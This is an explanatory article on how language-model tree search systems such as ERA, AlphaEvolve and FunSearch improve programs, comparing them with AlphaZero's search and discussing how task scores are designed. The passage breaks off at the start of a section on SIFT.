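# Tree search with language models for improving code: how AlphaZero-style search is applied to programs

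## What a search over programs does

Tree search with a language model improves a computer program by automated trial and error. The model writes a new version of the program, and a machine runs it and gives it a numerical score. A search rule then picks which existing version the model should rewrite next, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. The name and some of the mathematics come from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and, later, chess and shogi. Researchers have applied this method and closely related program searches to machine-learning contests, disease forecasts, data-centre scheduling and unsolved problems in mathematics.

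### One turn of the loop

Forecasting hospital admissions is a convenient small example. Every week, research teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) their forecasts of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. For each place and week, a team gives 23 quantiles. The true count should fall below the 0.9 quantile, for example, nine times in ten. Forecasts are scored by the weighted interval score, an error measure that rises when the forecast is far from the real count and when the quantiles are spread too widely, so a team can't get a good score just by giving wide ranges.

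Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, gave this task to Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), Google's system that joins a language model to a tree search. The starting script takes the past data and a table of rows to forecast, and returns the average of the past figures for every row, so California and Wyoming get the same forecast. The script is worthless as epidemiology, but it runs, returns data in the right shape, and has a score. The model receives it in a prompt with instructions to write a new definition of the function that "will generalize well" and to leave cross-validation (checking a method on data kept out of the fitting) to the scoring code.

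On each turn of the loop, the search software picks one of the programs it has so far; on the first turn there is only the averaging script. It builds a prompt from the problem description, the chosen program's code and score, and the logs from that program's last run, which may contain an error message or a warning. The language model returns a complete new script, perhaps one that predicts next week's admissions from the last six weeks. This script, called a candidate program, runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where faulty code can do little harm. The scoring code then compares its forecasts with admissions from past weeks. The software records the new code, its score and the program it came from, and starts the next turn.

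On the COVID task, an average turn used about 9,600 tokens of prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), 3,400 tokens of reply and 1.2 minutes of running time on an ordinary processor. A full run had 2,000 turns. Other tasks are far slower. In one that involved predicting neuron activity in a zebrafish brain, each candidate program ran for more than three hours on a graphics processor.

The language model's parameters stay fixed throughout the search. Only the stock of programs changes, and with it the material for the prompts. A simpler method, best-of-N, asks the same model the same question many times, say 2,000, and keeps the best answer. Every search ought to beat best-of-N. The search loop differs from it because later prompts contain earlier successes.

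Other systems follow much the same cycle. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) shows the loop of Google DeepMind's system of the same name in six lines of code. The software samples a parent program and a few others as inspiration, builds a prompt, gets a proposed change from the model, applies it to the parent, runs the evaluator, and adds the result to a database.

### Why the record is a tree

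In ERA each new program has one parent, the program whose code was in the prompt. A parent can have many children, because a language model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different scripts. These parent-child links form a tree, with the averaging script at the root and each candidate program as a node. Expanding a node means asking the model for a new program based on that node's code, then running and scoring the result.

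In an invented example, the averaging script has an error of 100. One rewrite, B, repeats last week's figure and has an error of 60. A second rewrite of the averaging script fits a regression and crashes. B's child, D, adds a seasonal pattern and lowers the error to 50. D's child uses a small neural network, and its error is 55. Because the search keeps a record of earlier programs, it can return to D for another attempt, to B, or to the root for something quite different, instead of continuing from the neural network.

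The obvious alternative is a single long conversation in which the model sees everything it has tried. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, argue against it. AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, is a system from the company Weco AI that writes machine-learning code. In the conversational design the prompt grows with every attempt until it fills the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. AIDE instead keeps all its scripts in a tree and builds each prompt from one node plus a short summary of past attempts. Jiang and colleagues state the problem as an optimisation. Let S be the set of all possible programs and let h be a function that gives each program s a number h(s). The goal is

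s* = argmax h(s), over all s in S,

that is, the program with the highest score. (For an error measure, flip the sign.) They call h "stateless": the score depends on the program alone and has nothing to do with the route by which the search reached it. Because of this, the software can compare a program from turn 3 with one from turn 900 and resume from either. In practice the comparison is a little less clean, since a script that trains a model from random starting values may score slightly differently each time it runs.

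In a search over programs, each node of the tree is a complete program and each edge is a rewrite. Much of the work on mathematical reasoning uses a different kind of tree, in which a node holds a partial argument, each edge adds a step, and the finished answer is a whole path. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two kinds and describes search over complete solutions as "finding an optimal node". Because every node is a complete program, a user can stop the search at any time and keep the best one found so far.

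Some program searches don't keep a strict tree. AlphaEvolve includes several earlier programs in its prompts, so a new program can draw on more than one of them, and the search record is closer to a pool of programs with loosely defined ancestry.

### A score to raise and no known best answer

The loop needs a scorable task, meaning a problem whose solutions a machine can run and grade with a number. This number, the task score, may measure accuracy, error, speed or anything else a program can compute. The person who sets up the search needs to know how to grade an attempt, but not how to solve the problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe such problems as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve".

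The main example in "Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models" is the cap set problem. The problem uses a grid of points with n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and asks for the largest set of points in which no three lie on a line, counting lines that leave one side of the grid and re-enter at the other. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest such set has four. When the paper appeared, mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions a brute-force search would face around 3^1,600 possibilities, but checking one proposed set is easy. A short program confirms that no three points are in line and counts the points, which gives the score.

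These tasks are open-ended in the sense that no one has the right answer to compare a program against, so there is no way to tell when the search has found it. The hospital forecasts are open-ended too, because an error of zero would require perfect foresight and no one knows how far below the current best error a good method could go. The search therefore runs until it has used up its search budget, which is the amount of computing, model use or money its owner allows. It then returns the best program it has found, though a better one may well exist.

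Many programming tasks are instead judged pass or fail. Someone wants a function that sorts a list, writes ten tests for it, and accepts any program that passes all ten. Systems such as AlphaCode and OpenAI's Codex work mostly in this setting, generating code in one go from a description. Once a program passes, finding a second one adds nothing. Before then, the tests give little guidance, because if the only result is "fail", a program one character away from correct looks the same as nonsense. A graded score can separate a poor forecast from a slightly better one, and the next rewrite can build on that small improvement.

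Requiring an automatic evaluator rules out many problems. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve therefore cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments. In the *Nature* version of the ERA paper, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) distinguish optimising a predictive program from making a scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and underlying theory. They think their system can go some way towards discovery, but most of the paper's tasks involve optimising predictive programs.

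### Exploration, exploitation and the borrowed search method

Once the tree holds a few hundred programs, the search has to divide its remaining turns among them. It can rewrite programs that already score well (exploitation) or weaker or neglected ones in case they lead to better programs (exploration). A search that only exploits tends to get stuck on a design that no small change improves, but exploring all the time wastes most of the turns on bad programs.

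The upper confidence bound is a standard way to strike the balance. It comes from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and it ranks each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

average + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of plays, n is the number of plays on this machine, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose payouts run from 0 to 1 and the gambler has played 100 times, 90 on machine A with an average of 0.70 and 10 on machine B with an average of 0.55. With c = √2, A's score is 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02 and B's is 0.55 + 0.96 = 1.51, so the next play goes to B. Each play of B shrinks its bonus, so if its average stays low, the gambler eventually returns to A.

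Monte Carlo tree search applies this idea to games, where each choice leads to further choices. It repeats four steps.

In the selection step, the search starts at the current board position and moves down the tree, taking the move with the highest upper confidence bound at each position. It stops when it reaches a position that still has untried moves.

The search then expands the tree by adding one of those untried moves as a new node. The tree therefore grows fastest along the lines of play that look promising.

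In the evaluation step, the search estimates how good the new position is. The classic method is a rollout, in which the computer plays the game to its end with random or roughly sensible moves and records who won. AlphaZero uses a neural network's estimate instead.

The search backs up the new result by updating the average result and visit count of every position from the new node to the root. A win found deep in the tree raises the estimated value of the moves that led to it, and the next descent uses the updated averages and counts.

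In a search over programs, choosing a program corresponds to selection, asking the model for a rewrite to expansion, and running the code to evaluation. The search needs no rollouts because it can run and score a complete program directly. Selection changes more, because the possible rewrites of a program are not finite in number, unlike the legal moves in a Go position. ERA's selection rule adapts PUCT, the formula AlphaZero uses for selection.

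### A short history

Searching over programs is much older than language models. John Koza's 1994 paper on genetic programming described how to breed programs by a process like natural selection. The computer keeps a population of programs, grades each with a fitness function, and makes new ones from the better performers by random mutation and by crossover, which swaps fragments of code between two parents. Aygün and colleagues call genetic programming a foundation of their work and its fitness function a direct counterpart of their quality score. In ERA, a language model rewrites the code in ways that partly reflect what the code does, whereas the older method mostly made random edits. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, instead searches through a set of model types and settings, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a person with knowledge of the field usually has to define first.

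FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023 by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, paired a language model with an automatic evaluator in an evolutionary loop. It evolved one short function inside a program skeleton written by a person, using on the order of a million samples from a fast model. Weco AI released its first AIDE results in April 2024 and the paper in February 2025. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 and presented it as the successor to FunSearch. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists later open-source projects along similar lines, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

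The ERA preprint appeared in September 2025. The team had developed the system on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions with public leaderboards, and added a way to feed ideas from research papers into the prompt. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026. On the same day, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced that Google was gradually opening Computational Discovery, an experimental tool for scientists built with ERA and AlphaEvolve, to trusted testers. AlphaEvolve also became a commercial product, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced on Google Cloud as a private preview in December 2025. Google made it generally available in July 2026.

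## What carries over from AlphaGo and AlphaZero

ERA uses a formula adapted from AlphaZero to choose which program to rewrite next. In AlphaZero, the formula is part of a larger design in which a tree search and a neural network train each other, and most of that design doesn't carry over to programs.

### How AlphaZero searches

The first AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, started from random play and knew only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero does this with a single neural network. The network takes a board position s and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is a number estimating how the game will end, where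 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. A simulation walks down the tree of positions examined so far, and at each position it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before the search tried it. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have taken the move, N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and c sets the weight of exploration. The rule is called PUCT, short for "predictor + upper confidence bound applied to trees". Like the slot-machine formula, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to an average, but its bonus is proportional to the prior, so the search concentrates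 its early visits on moves with a high prior.

Suppose, with invented numbers and c = 1, that a position has three moves and 100 visits so far.

| Move | Q | Prior | Visits | PUCT score | Score if all priors were 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 82 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The next simulation selects B. Its average is worse than A's, but it has had few visits and the network gave it a reasonable prior. C has the same average and number of visits as B, but it is not selected because its prior is low. With equal priors, B and C would tie.

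When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search then backs up this value along the path, updating each move's N and Q. It reverses the value's sign at every other level because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations helps because a neural network sometimes evaluates a position very inaccurately, and such errors tend to cancel out over a large group of positions. The alpha-beta search in traditional chess programs instead passes the value of the best reply up the tree, along with the largest error. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, and lost none of their 100 games.

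After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses its move by visit count. In matches it plays the most visited move, and in training it picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits. A move gets many visits only if its average value stays high over repeated simulations, whereas a high average after two visits may be luck.

The visit counts also train the network. Let π be the share of visits each move received, and let z be the final result of the game. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

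l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network's value v matches the actual result, and the second is small when its policy p matches the visit shares π. The third discourages very large parameters, and its c is a different constant from the one in PUCT. Since the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide to good moves than the policy the search started with. The network learns to predict in one step what took 800 simulations, so the next search starts from better priors and values. For chess, training repeated this cycle for nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips producing the games.

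### Algorithm design as a board game

The most literal way to apply AlphaZero to algorithm design is to make the design process a game and train a network to play it. DeepMind did this twice before researchers switched to language models for writing candidate algorithms.

AlphaTensor, introduced in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications of single numbers for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and using his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor's search relied on a known equivalence between matrix multiplication of a given size and a fixed three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, called a tensor. Any way of writing that tensor as a sum of R simple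 tensors, each built from three lists of numbers, gives a method that needs R multiplications.

The game starts with the full tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers and subtracts the simple tensor they define. The player wins by reaching a tensor of zeros. Each move gives a reward of −1, so the shortest winning game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. If the player runs out of moves first, it receives a further penalty based on how much of the tensor is left. A won game always gives a correct algorithm, because the subtracted tensors add up to the original.

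AlphaTensor's game has more than 10^12 possible moves in most cases of interest, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so the program can't list them all. Instead, its network samples K moves at each new position, and PUCT chooses only among those. Fawzi and colleagues also replaced AlphaZero's average-case value with a "risk-seeking" one, which gives more weight to the best outcomes. They did this because the game has no opponent or chance events, and finding one excellent game mattered more than playing well on average. To help train the network, they generated five million practice problems with known answers by adding up random simple tensors. Training took about a week.

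AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's. It works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In another version, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for measured speed on a particular chip. The methods it found beat Strassen's on the chip they were tuned for and did less well on another.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes AlphaDev, which searched for faster versions of the small routines that sort a handful of items. Sorting software calls these routines repeatedly when sorting long lists, so small savings add up. AlphaDev treats writing a routine as a game. The board is the program written so far, together with the contents of the processor's memory after running it, and each move adds one processor instruction. The reward depends on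 whether the program sorts test inputs correctly and on its speed, judged by its length or measured running time. AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three items in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and one that sorts five items in 42 instead of 46. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines.

In both projects, people had to find a game whose moves covered all the algorithms they cared about, then train a network to play it. Hospital forecasting has no obvious game of this kind. A forecasting script may run to hundreds of lines and use large software libraries, and a half-written script usually can't be scored.

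### What changes when a model rewrites whole programs

If a language model can already write code, the search does not need a special game, and each move can rewrite the whole program. A comparison with ERA shows that this changes nearly every component of AlphaZero.

| Component | AlphaZero | ERA | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A board position | A complete program, with its score and logs | Changed |
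| Move | A legal move from a known list | A rewrite sampled from the language model | Changed |
| Prior | The network's probability for each move | The same number for every program in the tree | Dropped in effect |
| Value | The network's forecast of the result | The program's own task score, converted to a rank | Changed |
| Backup | Visit counts and average values pass up the path | Only visit counts pass up | Visits kept, values dropped |
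| Training loop | Search results train the network | The model's parameters stay fixed | Dropped |

The change with the widest consequences is that rewrites of a program can't be listed in advance the way moves in a game can. AlphaZero's network has 4,672 outputs for chess moves and 362 for Go, and the rules exclude the illegal ones. If a language model had just two sensible choices at each of 100 places in a script, there would be about 10^30 different rewrites. Aygün and colleagues call this the "critical difference from AlphaZero". Because a search can never try every rewrite of a program, as it can every move from a chess position, ERA leaves every node open to expansion. Instead of walking down from the root, it computes a PUCT score for every program in the tree on each turn and rewrites the one with the highest score, a procedure known as flat tree search.

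In AlphaZero, a heavily visited branch loses some of its exploration bonus near the top of the tree, which makes everything below it harder to reach. ERA doesn't walk down the tree, so earlier visits to a crowded family don't make its newest program harder to reach. That program starts with a visit count of one, like any other new program, although its ancestors lose bonus as the family grows. The exploration bonus therefore does less to steer ERA away from a whole family of similar programs than it does to steer AlphaZero away from a whole line of play.

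ERA can use an equal prior because it chooses among programs that it has already run and scored, whereas AlphaZero needs a prior to decide which untried moves to explore. The language model still fills much of the policy network's role because it determines which rewrites are generated, but its influence now comes through sampling instead of a term in the formula. AlphaTensor had already moved partway toward equal priors. It set each move's prior to that move's share of the K samples, so if all K moves differed, each got a prior of 1/K.

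A program search also has no opponent or final position, and it doesn't need rollouts. AlphaZero's value for a chess position predicts the result of good play from there, whereas ERA's rank, which comes from running the program, measures only how good the program is now. A mediocre program may be the start of a much better design, but only the exploration bonus can bring the search back to it.

Aygün and colleagues' search also doesn't average the results of a program's descendants into its rank. They write in the Methods section that they use the tree to "count visits and compute mean values", but their pseudocode never computes a mean. It only adds one visit to each ancestor of a new program. If ten rewrites of a program crash, the program loses part of its bonus but keeps its own score. Many other code searches do pass scores up the tree, but Wei and colleagues list the maximum as the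 usual choice for code, and the average or sum for mathematical reasoning. The maximum suits a search that only has to produce one good program.

Slow evaluation rules out AlphaZero's training loop, at least for a single task. An average candidate program took 1.2 minutes on the COVID task, and AlphaZero could examine nearly six million chess positions in that time. The best score in ERA's searches levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs, whereas AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds for a single training move. A thousand scored programs for one problem give a network very little training data, and many of them are variations on the same few designs.

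AlphaZero's search outputs visit counts, which are used to choose the move and train the network. ERA uses visit counts only to allocate search effort, and returns the program with the best task score regardless of how often it was visited.

### The dispute over ERA's ancestry

Several referees asked what ERA owes to AlphaZero, and *Nature* published their reports with the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. Referee 1 thought the paper well motivated because Monte Carlo tree search had done so well in games and planning. But Referee 7 called the choice of tree search "undermotivated" because, as far as the referee could see, the main argument for it was that the method had "worked well for AlphaGo and related systems".

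Referee 7's objection is reasonable, because the search rule was only part of what made AlphaZero strong. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs with traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than programs with alpha-beta search. AlphaZero did better because of its learned network, and ERA has no network that learns from its search. ERA has a language model with broad knowledge of programming and, on tasks like these, a direct score for every candidate. Those may well be enough, but AlphaZero's record in chess and Go is not evidence that they are.

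The authors' better defence is that they tried other designs. Part of the team spent about six months improving the system on Kaggle competitions, and Aygün and colleagues report that the simple version they published did best overall. They told Referee 5 that it had also clearly beaten greedy algorithms, which always build on the best result so far, but gave no figures in that reply. Referee 7 suggested using the existing search trees to work out what would have happened if ERA had always rewritten the newest program, or always the best one. The authors called this a good point but answered with the comparison to best-of-N, which doesn't show whether the exploration bonus helps.

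The second disagreement was about FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier program search. In the 2025 preprint, Aygün and colleagues wrote that their system, ERA, "generalizes the search process" by using tree search. Referee 7 disagreed, calling tree search a different class of algorithm with different properties. The referee was right, because a generalisation of FunSearch would have to include it as a special case. ERA does not, since it builds each prompt from one parent program, while FunSearch puts several earlier programs into a prompt.

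In their February 2026 reply, the authors agreed that their algorithm, ERA, was "more than a generalization of FunSearch", though the referee had not said quite that, and reported that they had updated the text. They also told Referee 1 that their system "generalizes the search process". The published paper drops the claim and describes AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, as "similar in spirit" to ERA's tree search. It also adds a sentence, missing from the preprint, that places ERA closer to Flat-UCB than to any form of Monte Carlo tree search, including AlphaZero's. Flat-UCB chooses among all the candidates directly, as in a multi-armed bandit problem, instead of walking down the tree.

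Referee 7 suggested a better argument for tree search, that ERA had needed far fewer evaluations than FunSearch. The authors agreed that ERA was more sample-efficient than evolutionary methods, including AlphaEvolve, but said they were still running benchmarks and weren't ready to make a definitive statement. The gap with FunSearch is hard to interpret because FunSearch used an older and weaker language model, and AlphaEvolve, which is also an evolutionary method, had already needed far fewer evaluations than FunSearch. A stronger model could explain much of the difference.

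The most informative comparison is with AlphaEvolve, but it is mostly unpublished. The authors told the referees that internal tests at Google found the two systems' performance "largely similar". They also told Referee 1 that the paper's main novelty was not algorithmic, and they saw its contribution as the range of scientific tasks on which the system beat published methods. If the internal tests hold up, the choice between AlphaZero's formula and an evolutionary rule matters less than what the two systems share: a capable model, an automatic score and a record of earlier programs.

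### Systems that put learning back

Some searches with language models restore the parts that ERA leaves out. Wei and colleagues describe several, most of them for mathematics.

PG-TD, a 2023 system that generates code and checks it with tests, and rStar, a 2024 system for reasoning problems, bring back the prior by adding the language model's probabilities to the selection formula. The search then favors nodes that have done well so far and to which the model assigns high probability. These probabilities play nearly the same role as P(s,a) in AlphaZero.

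Other systems train a model to estimate value. ReST-MCTS* and TS-LLM use a trained model to judge partial solutions, which guides the search before an answer is complete. LLaMA-Berry trains a model to predict which of two complete solutions is better and ranks solutions from these comparisons. Such estimates are useful when a real score is missing or arrives late, but a poor estimate will make the search waste compute on weak candidates. ERA needs them less because its tasks give every finished program a real score. A learned estimate can help more in code repair, where tests often give only a pass or fail result.

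A few systems, including TS-LLM and rStar-Math, repeat AlphaZero's full loop. They train on the solutions their search finds, then search again with the improved model. Mathematics suits this approach because it has many thousands of problems with checkable answers, and what a model learns on one can help with the next. A search for a better hospital forecasting program works on a single problem and produces little training data. AlphaTensor got around a similar shortage by training one network on many matrix sizes at once and by making its own practice problems, since it is easy to choose an answer first and build the matching tensor from it. Nobody has an equally easy way to produce new forecasting problems whose best programs are already known.

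## Defining a score for code

ERA has no learned network to estimate how promising a program is, so it depends on the score that its user supplies. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 pointed out that ERA automates writing programs but leaves scoring them to the user, and that the first draft did not explain how a scientist would design a score. The authors agreed that they had left this out and added a note on designing scores.

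The score must be computed automatically, and it must be fine-grained enough to reward small gains, which a pass or fail result cannot do. It must also be quick to compute. On one processor, a search of 1,000 programs takes 20 hours if each program runs for 1.2 minutes, and nearly three years if each runs for a day.

Finally, a program should not be able to score well without doing the task. This is often the hardest condition to meet, because the search keeps whatever scores well. If speed were the whole score for a sorting routine, the highest-scoring program would be one that returns the list unsorted.

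### A score for an unsolved integral

Most of ERA's tasks already had a score that someone else had built, such as the CDC forecasting project's score for hospital admissions, but a problem in theoretical physics had none. The problem concerned cosmic strings, which are hypothetical thin defects left over from the early universe. A loop of cosmic string would emit gravitational waves, and the power at the Nth harmonic depends on an integral I(N, α), where α is an angle describing the loop. Earlier work had produced approximations for large N and partial solutions for odd N, but no exact formula covering every case.

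Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, attacked the integral with an adapted version of ERA's tree search. They had no data to predict, but they could calculate the integral numerically, to high precision, for any chosen N and α. Each candidate consisted of a written formula and a Python function that computed it. The scoring code called the function at random parameter values and measured

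error = |I_candidate(N, α) − I_numerical(N, α)|

The random values made it hard for a formula to succeed just by fitting a few known points. If a function crashed or its result diverged, the scoring code added the error message and the size of the error to the model's next prompt. The search tried about 600 candidates and discarded over 80% of them for algebraic mistakes or numerical breakdown. It found six different ways to solve the integral.

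A function that integrates numerically would have almost no error under this score, but it would contain no formula. Brenner and colleagues closed this loophole through the prompts rather than the score. The prompt asked for an elegant closed form (a finite expression in standard functions), and a later prompt ruled out numerical integration.

Instructions are a weaker safeguard, and the best of the six methods first took the form of an infinite sum. A researcher then gave the results to a larger model in a separate session, and that model reduced the sum to a finite expression and corrected an error in another of the six derivations. The scoring code ran only the Python function, so it could miss errors in the accompanying mathematics.

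The score also depends on the range of the random parameters. For N below about 15, all six methods agree closely with the numerical values. At N = 20, rounding errors make one of them fail completely, which a test limited to small N would miss.

Aygün and colleagues use this case to argue that designing a score takes expertise and creativity, and that users should expect to do it more than once. If the search produces a high-scoring program that misses the real goal, the user has to change the score and search again.

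### Scores from running the program

A value signal is anything a search uses to judge how promising a candidate program is. The most common is error or accuracy on validation data, which the candidate did not use for fitting. Even with this signal, the details of the formula can change which program scores highest.

One of ERA's tasks was to improve quad(), the standard Python function for numerical integration, on integrals where it gives wrong answers. Aygün and colleagues collected 38 such integrals with known solutions and used 19 of them for the search. They scored each answer by

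score = −log(1 + |(response − answer) / answer|)

Suppose program A is almost exact on 18 integrals but has a fractional error of 1,000 on the last, while program B is 50% off on all 19. The average fractional error is about 53 for A and 0.5 for B, so a plain average would favour B. With the logarithm, A averages −0.36 and B −0.41, so A scores slightly higher. A is the better choice if one disastrous case matters less than 18 good ones. The best program from the search came within 3% on 17 of the 19 integrals that Aygün and colleagues had held back.

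Computing a validation metric takes one run of the program per candidate, and the metric can mislead if it measures something slightly different from what the user wants. Referee 7 worried that ERA's COVID forecasts might be winning by a trick, since a low, constant forecast with narrow ranges can score very well in some phases of the epidemic. The revised paper added plots of the forecasts against the real counts, which the referee found helpful. The clearest advantage the referee could see was that ERA's ranges were narrower and still usually contained the true count.

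Referee 9 had a similar worry about ERA's genomics task, batch integration. Measurements of gene activity in single cells differ between laboratories for technical reasons, and the program has to remove those differences without erasing the biological ones. The referee noted that the benchmark's cell-type labels come partly from other models, and that a program may score well by removing real differences between patients. The referee thought ERA was simply improving the metric it was given.

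In other cases, a model predicts well for the wrong reason. When Google researchers used the system to model the neural circuits of a simulated zebrafish, the unconstrained search produced models that predicted activity through statistical shortcuts. The search recovered the mechanisms that drove the circuits only after the researchers supplied the wiring diagram.

#### Running time with correctness as a condition

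For software that already works, the score is often speed or cost, and a program must be correct to qualify. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, applied program search to 11 problems in computer systems. One problem was scheduling jobs on spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. The score was the average saving, and a scheduling policy was valid only if every job met its deadline. The search ran for 400 turns over five hours, cost less than $20, and found a policy that saved 7% more on average than the best published one.

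In a second search, with machines in several regions, the deadline condition ruled out some early candidates that cut costs aggressively and looked promising, because their jobs could not make up the accumulated delays. But the condition is strict, so a policy that misses one deadline in a thousand fails just like one that misses them all, and the score doesn't show which is closer to working. The Berkeley evaluator partly compensated by returning detailed statistics as well as the score.

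#### Several metrics at once

Another Berkeley task shows why speed alone is rarely enough for a score. Some language models consist of many specialist parts, called experts, spread over several graphics processors. When demand shifts, a balancing program copies the busy experts and rearranges them. The evaluator reported both balance and running time, because a program that rearranged nothing would be the fastest but would not balance the load. The starting program took about 540 milliseconds, and an unpublished version from a leading AI company reached the same balance in 19.6 milliseconds. The search found a program about five times faster than the company's, with similar balance.

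A score that combines several metrics has to weight them against each other, and the search will exploit any weighting that overvalues one of them. ERA's batch integration score averages 13 metrics over six datasets, 78 measurements in all. Each metric has its own scale, so the benchmark first runs control methods, some deliberately useless and some with access to the right answer, and rescales every result so that the worst control scores 0 and the best scores 1. A measurement that fails to compute counts as 0. The average can still hide a large loss on one metric if the others improve slightly.

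For a general forecasting program that had to work on 97 datasets, Aygün and colleagues instead used the geometric mean of each dataset's error relative to a simple baseline. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one dataset exactly cancels doubling it on another, so the datasets with the largest errors don't dominate the score as they would in an ordinary average.

### Stand-ins for slow evaluations

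When the real test takes too long, the search can use a faster one. In *Let the Barbarians In*, the follow-up to the Berkeley study, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) mostly ran programs in simulators. A simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system, and its code is small enough to fit in a prompt. The simulator for balancing experts had 168 lines. Most of their ten case studies took a few hours and cost at most a few tens of dollars. They warn that it is hard to build a simulator that is both fast and faithful for something as complicated as an operating system or a database.

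Another option is to run the real test on less data, but this can hide problems with memory and running time, as ERA's genomics results show. The search scored its programs on 20,000 cells, while the final benchmark used six datasets averaging some 290,000 cells each. Several programs that had done well on the small sample ran out of memory or time on the full data. One version of a method called BBKNN completed only 30 of the 78 measurements. The search had not selected against heavy memory use because it did no harm at 20,000 cells. Occasionally running the leading candidates at full size would have caught the problem.

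### Why ERA uses ranks

Scores differ widely in scale from task to task. In ERA's trials with several language models, the best batch integration scores lay between 0.61 and 0.68, while the errors on a flu forecasting task ran from about 61 to 107. ERA's selection formula adds an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant c, to each program's value. A bonus of 0.35 would outweigh every difference in the first set of scores and have almost no effect in the second, so a user would have to find a new c for each task.

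Aygün and colleagues avoid this by putting a rank score into the formula:

RankScore(u) = (Rank(u) − 1) / (|T| − 1)

Here |T| is the number of programs in the tree and Rank(u) is the position of program u, counting from the worst. The five programs from the invented forecasting example in the first section would get these rank scores, if a crash counts as the worst result:

| Program | Error | Rank | Rank score |
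|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that crashed | none | 1 | 0 |
| Averaging script | 100 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B, which repeats last week's figure | 60 | 3 | 0.50 |
| D's child, a neural network | 55 | 4 | 0.75 |
| D, with a seasonal pattern | 50 | 5 | 1 |

With c = 1, the value that worked well on Kaggle, a program with no children in this tree gets a bonus of about 0.35, a little more than one step in rank. The bonus would be the same if the errors were a thousand times smaller, so the same c can be used for every task.

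Rank scores discard the size of a gain. If D's error were 5 instead of 50, its rank score would still be 1, so the search would favour a breakthrough no more than a tiny improvement. A program's rank score also depends on the other programs. If the search adds five near-copies of D with errors between 50 and 55, B's score falls from 0.50 to 0.22 even though B hasn't changed. The language model still receives the chosen program's actual score in its prompt, so the lost information affects only which program is chosen.

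The design of the task score still matters when programs are ranked. In the integration example, the logarithm determines whether program A or program B comes first, and the rank score only records that order.

### SIFT: a model as judge

A language model can also judge a program by reading it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, September 2026) describes SIFT, a system that uses such judgements to guide a search while slower tests are still running. SIFT searches over coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software that lets it edit files and run tests. To expand a node, a model reads an agent's failure logs and writes a patch to that agent's software.

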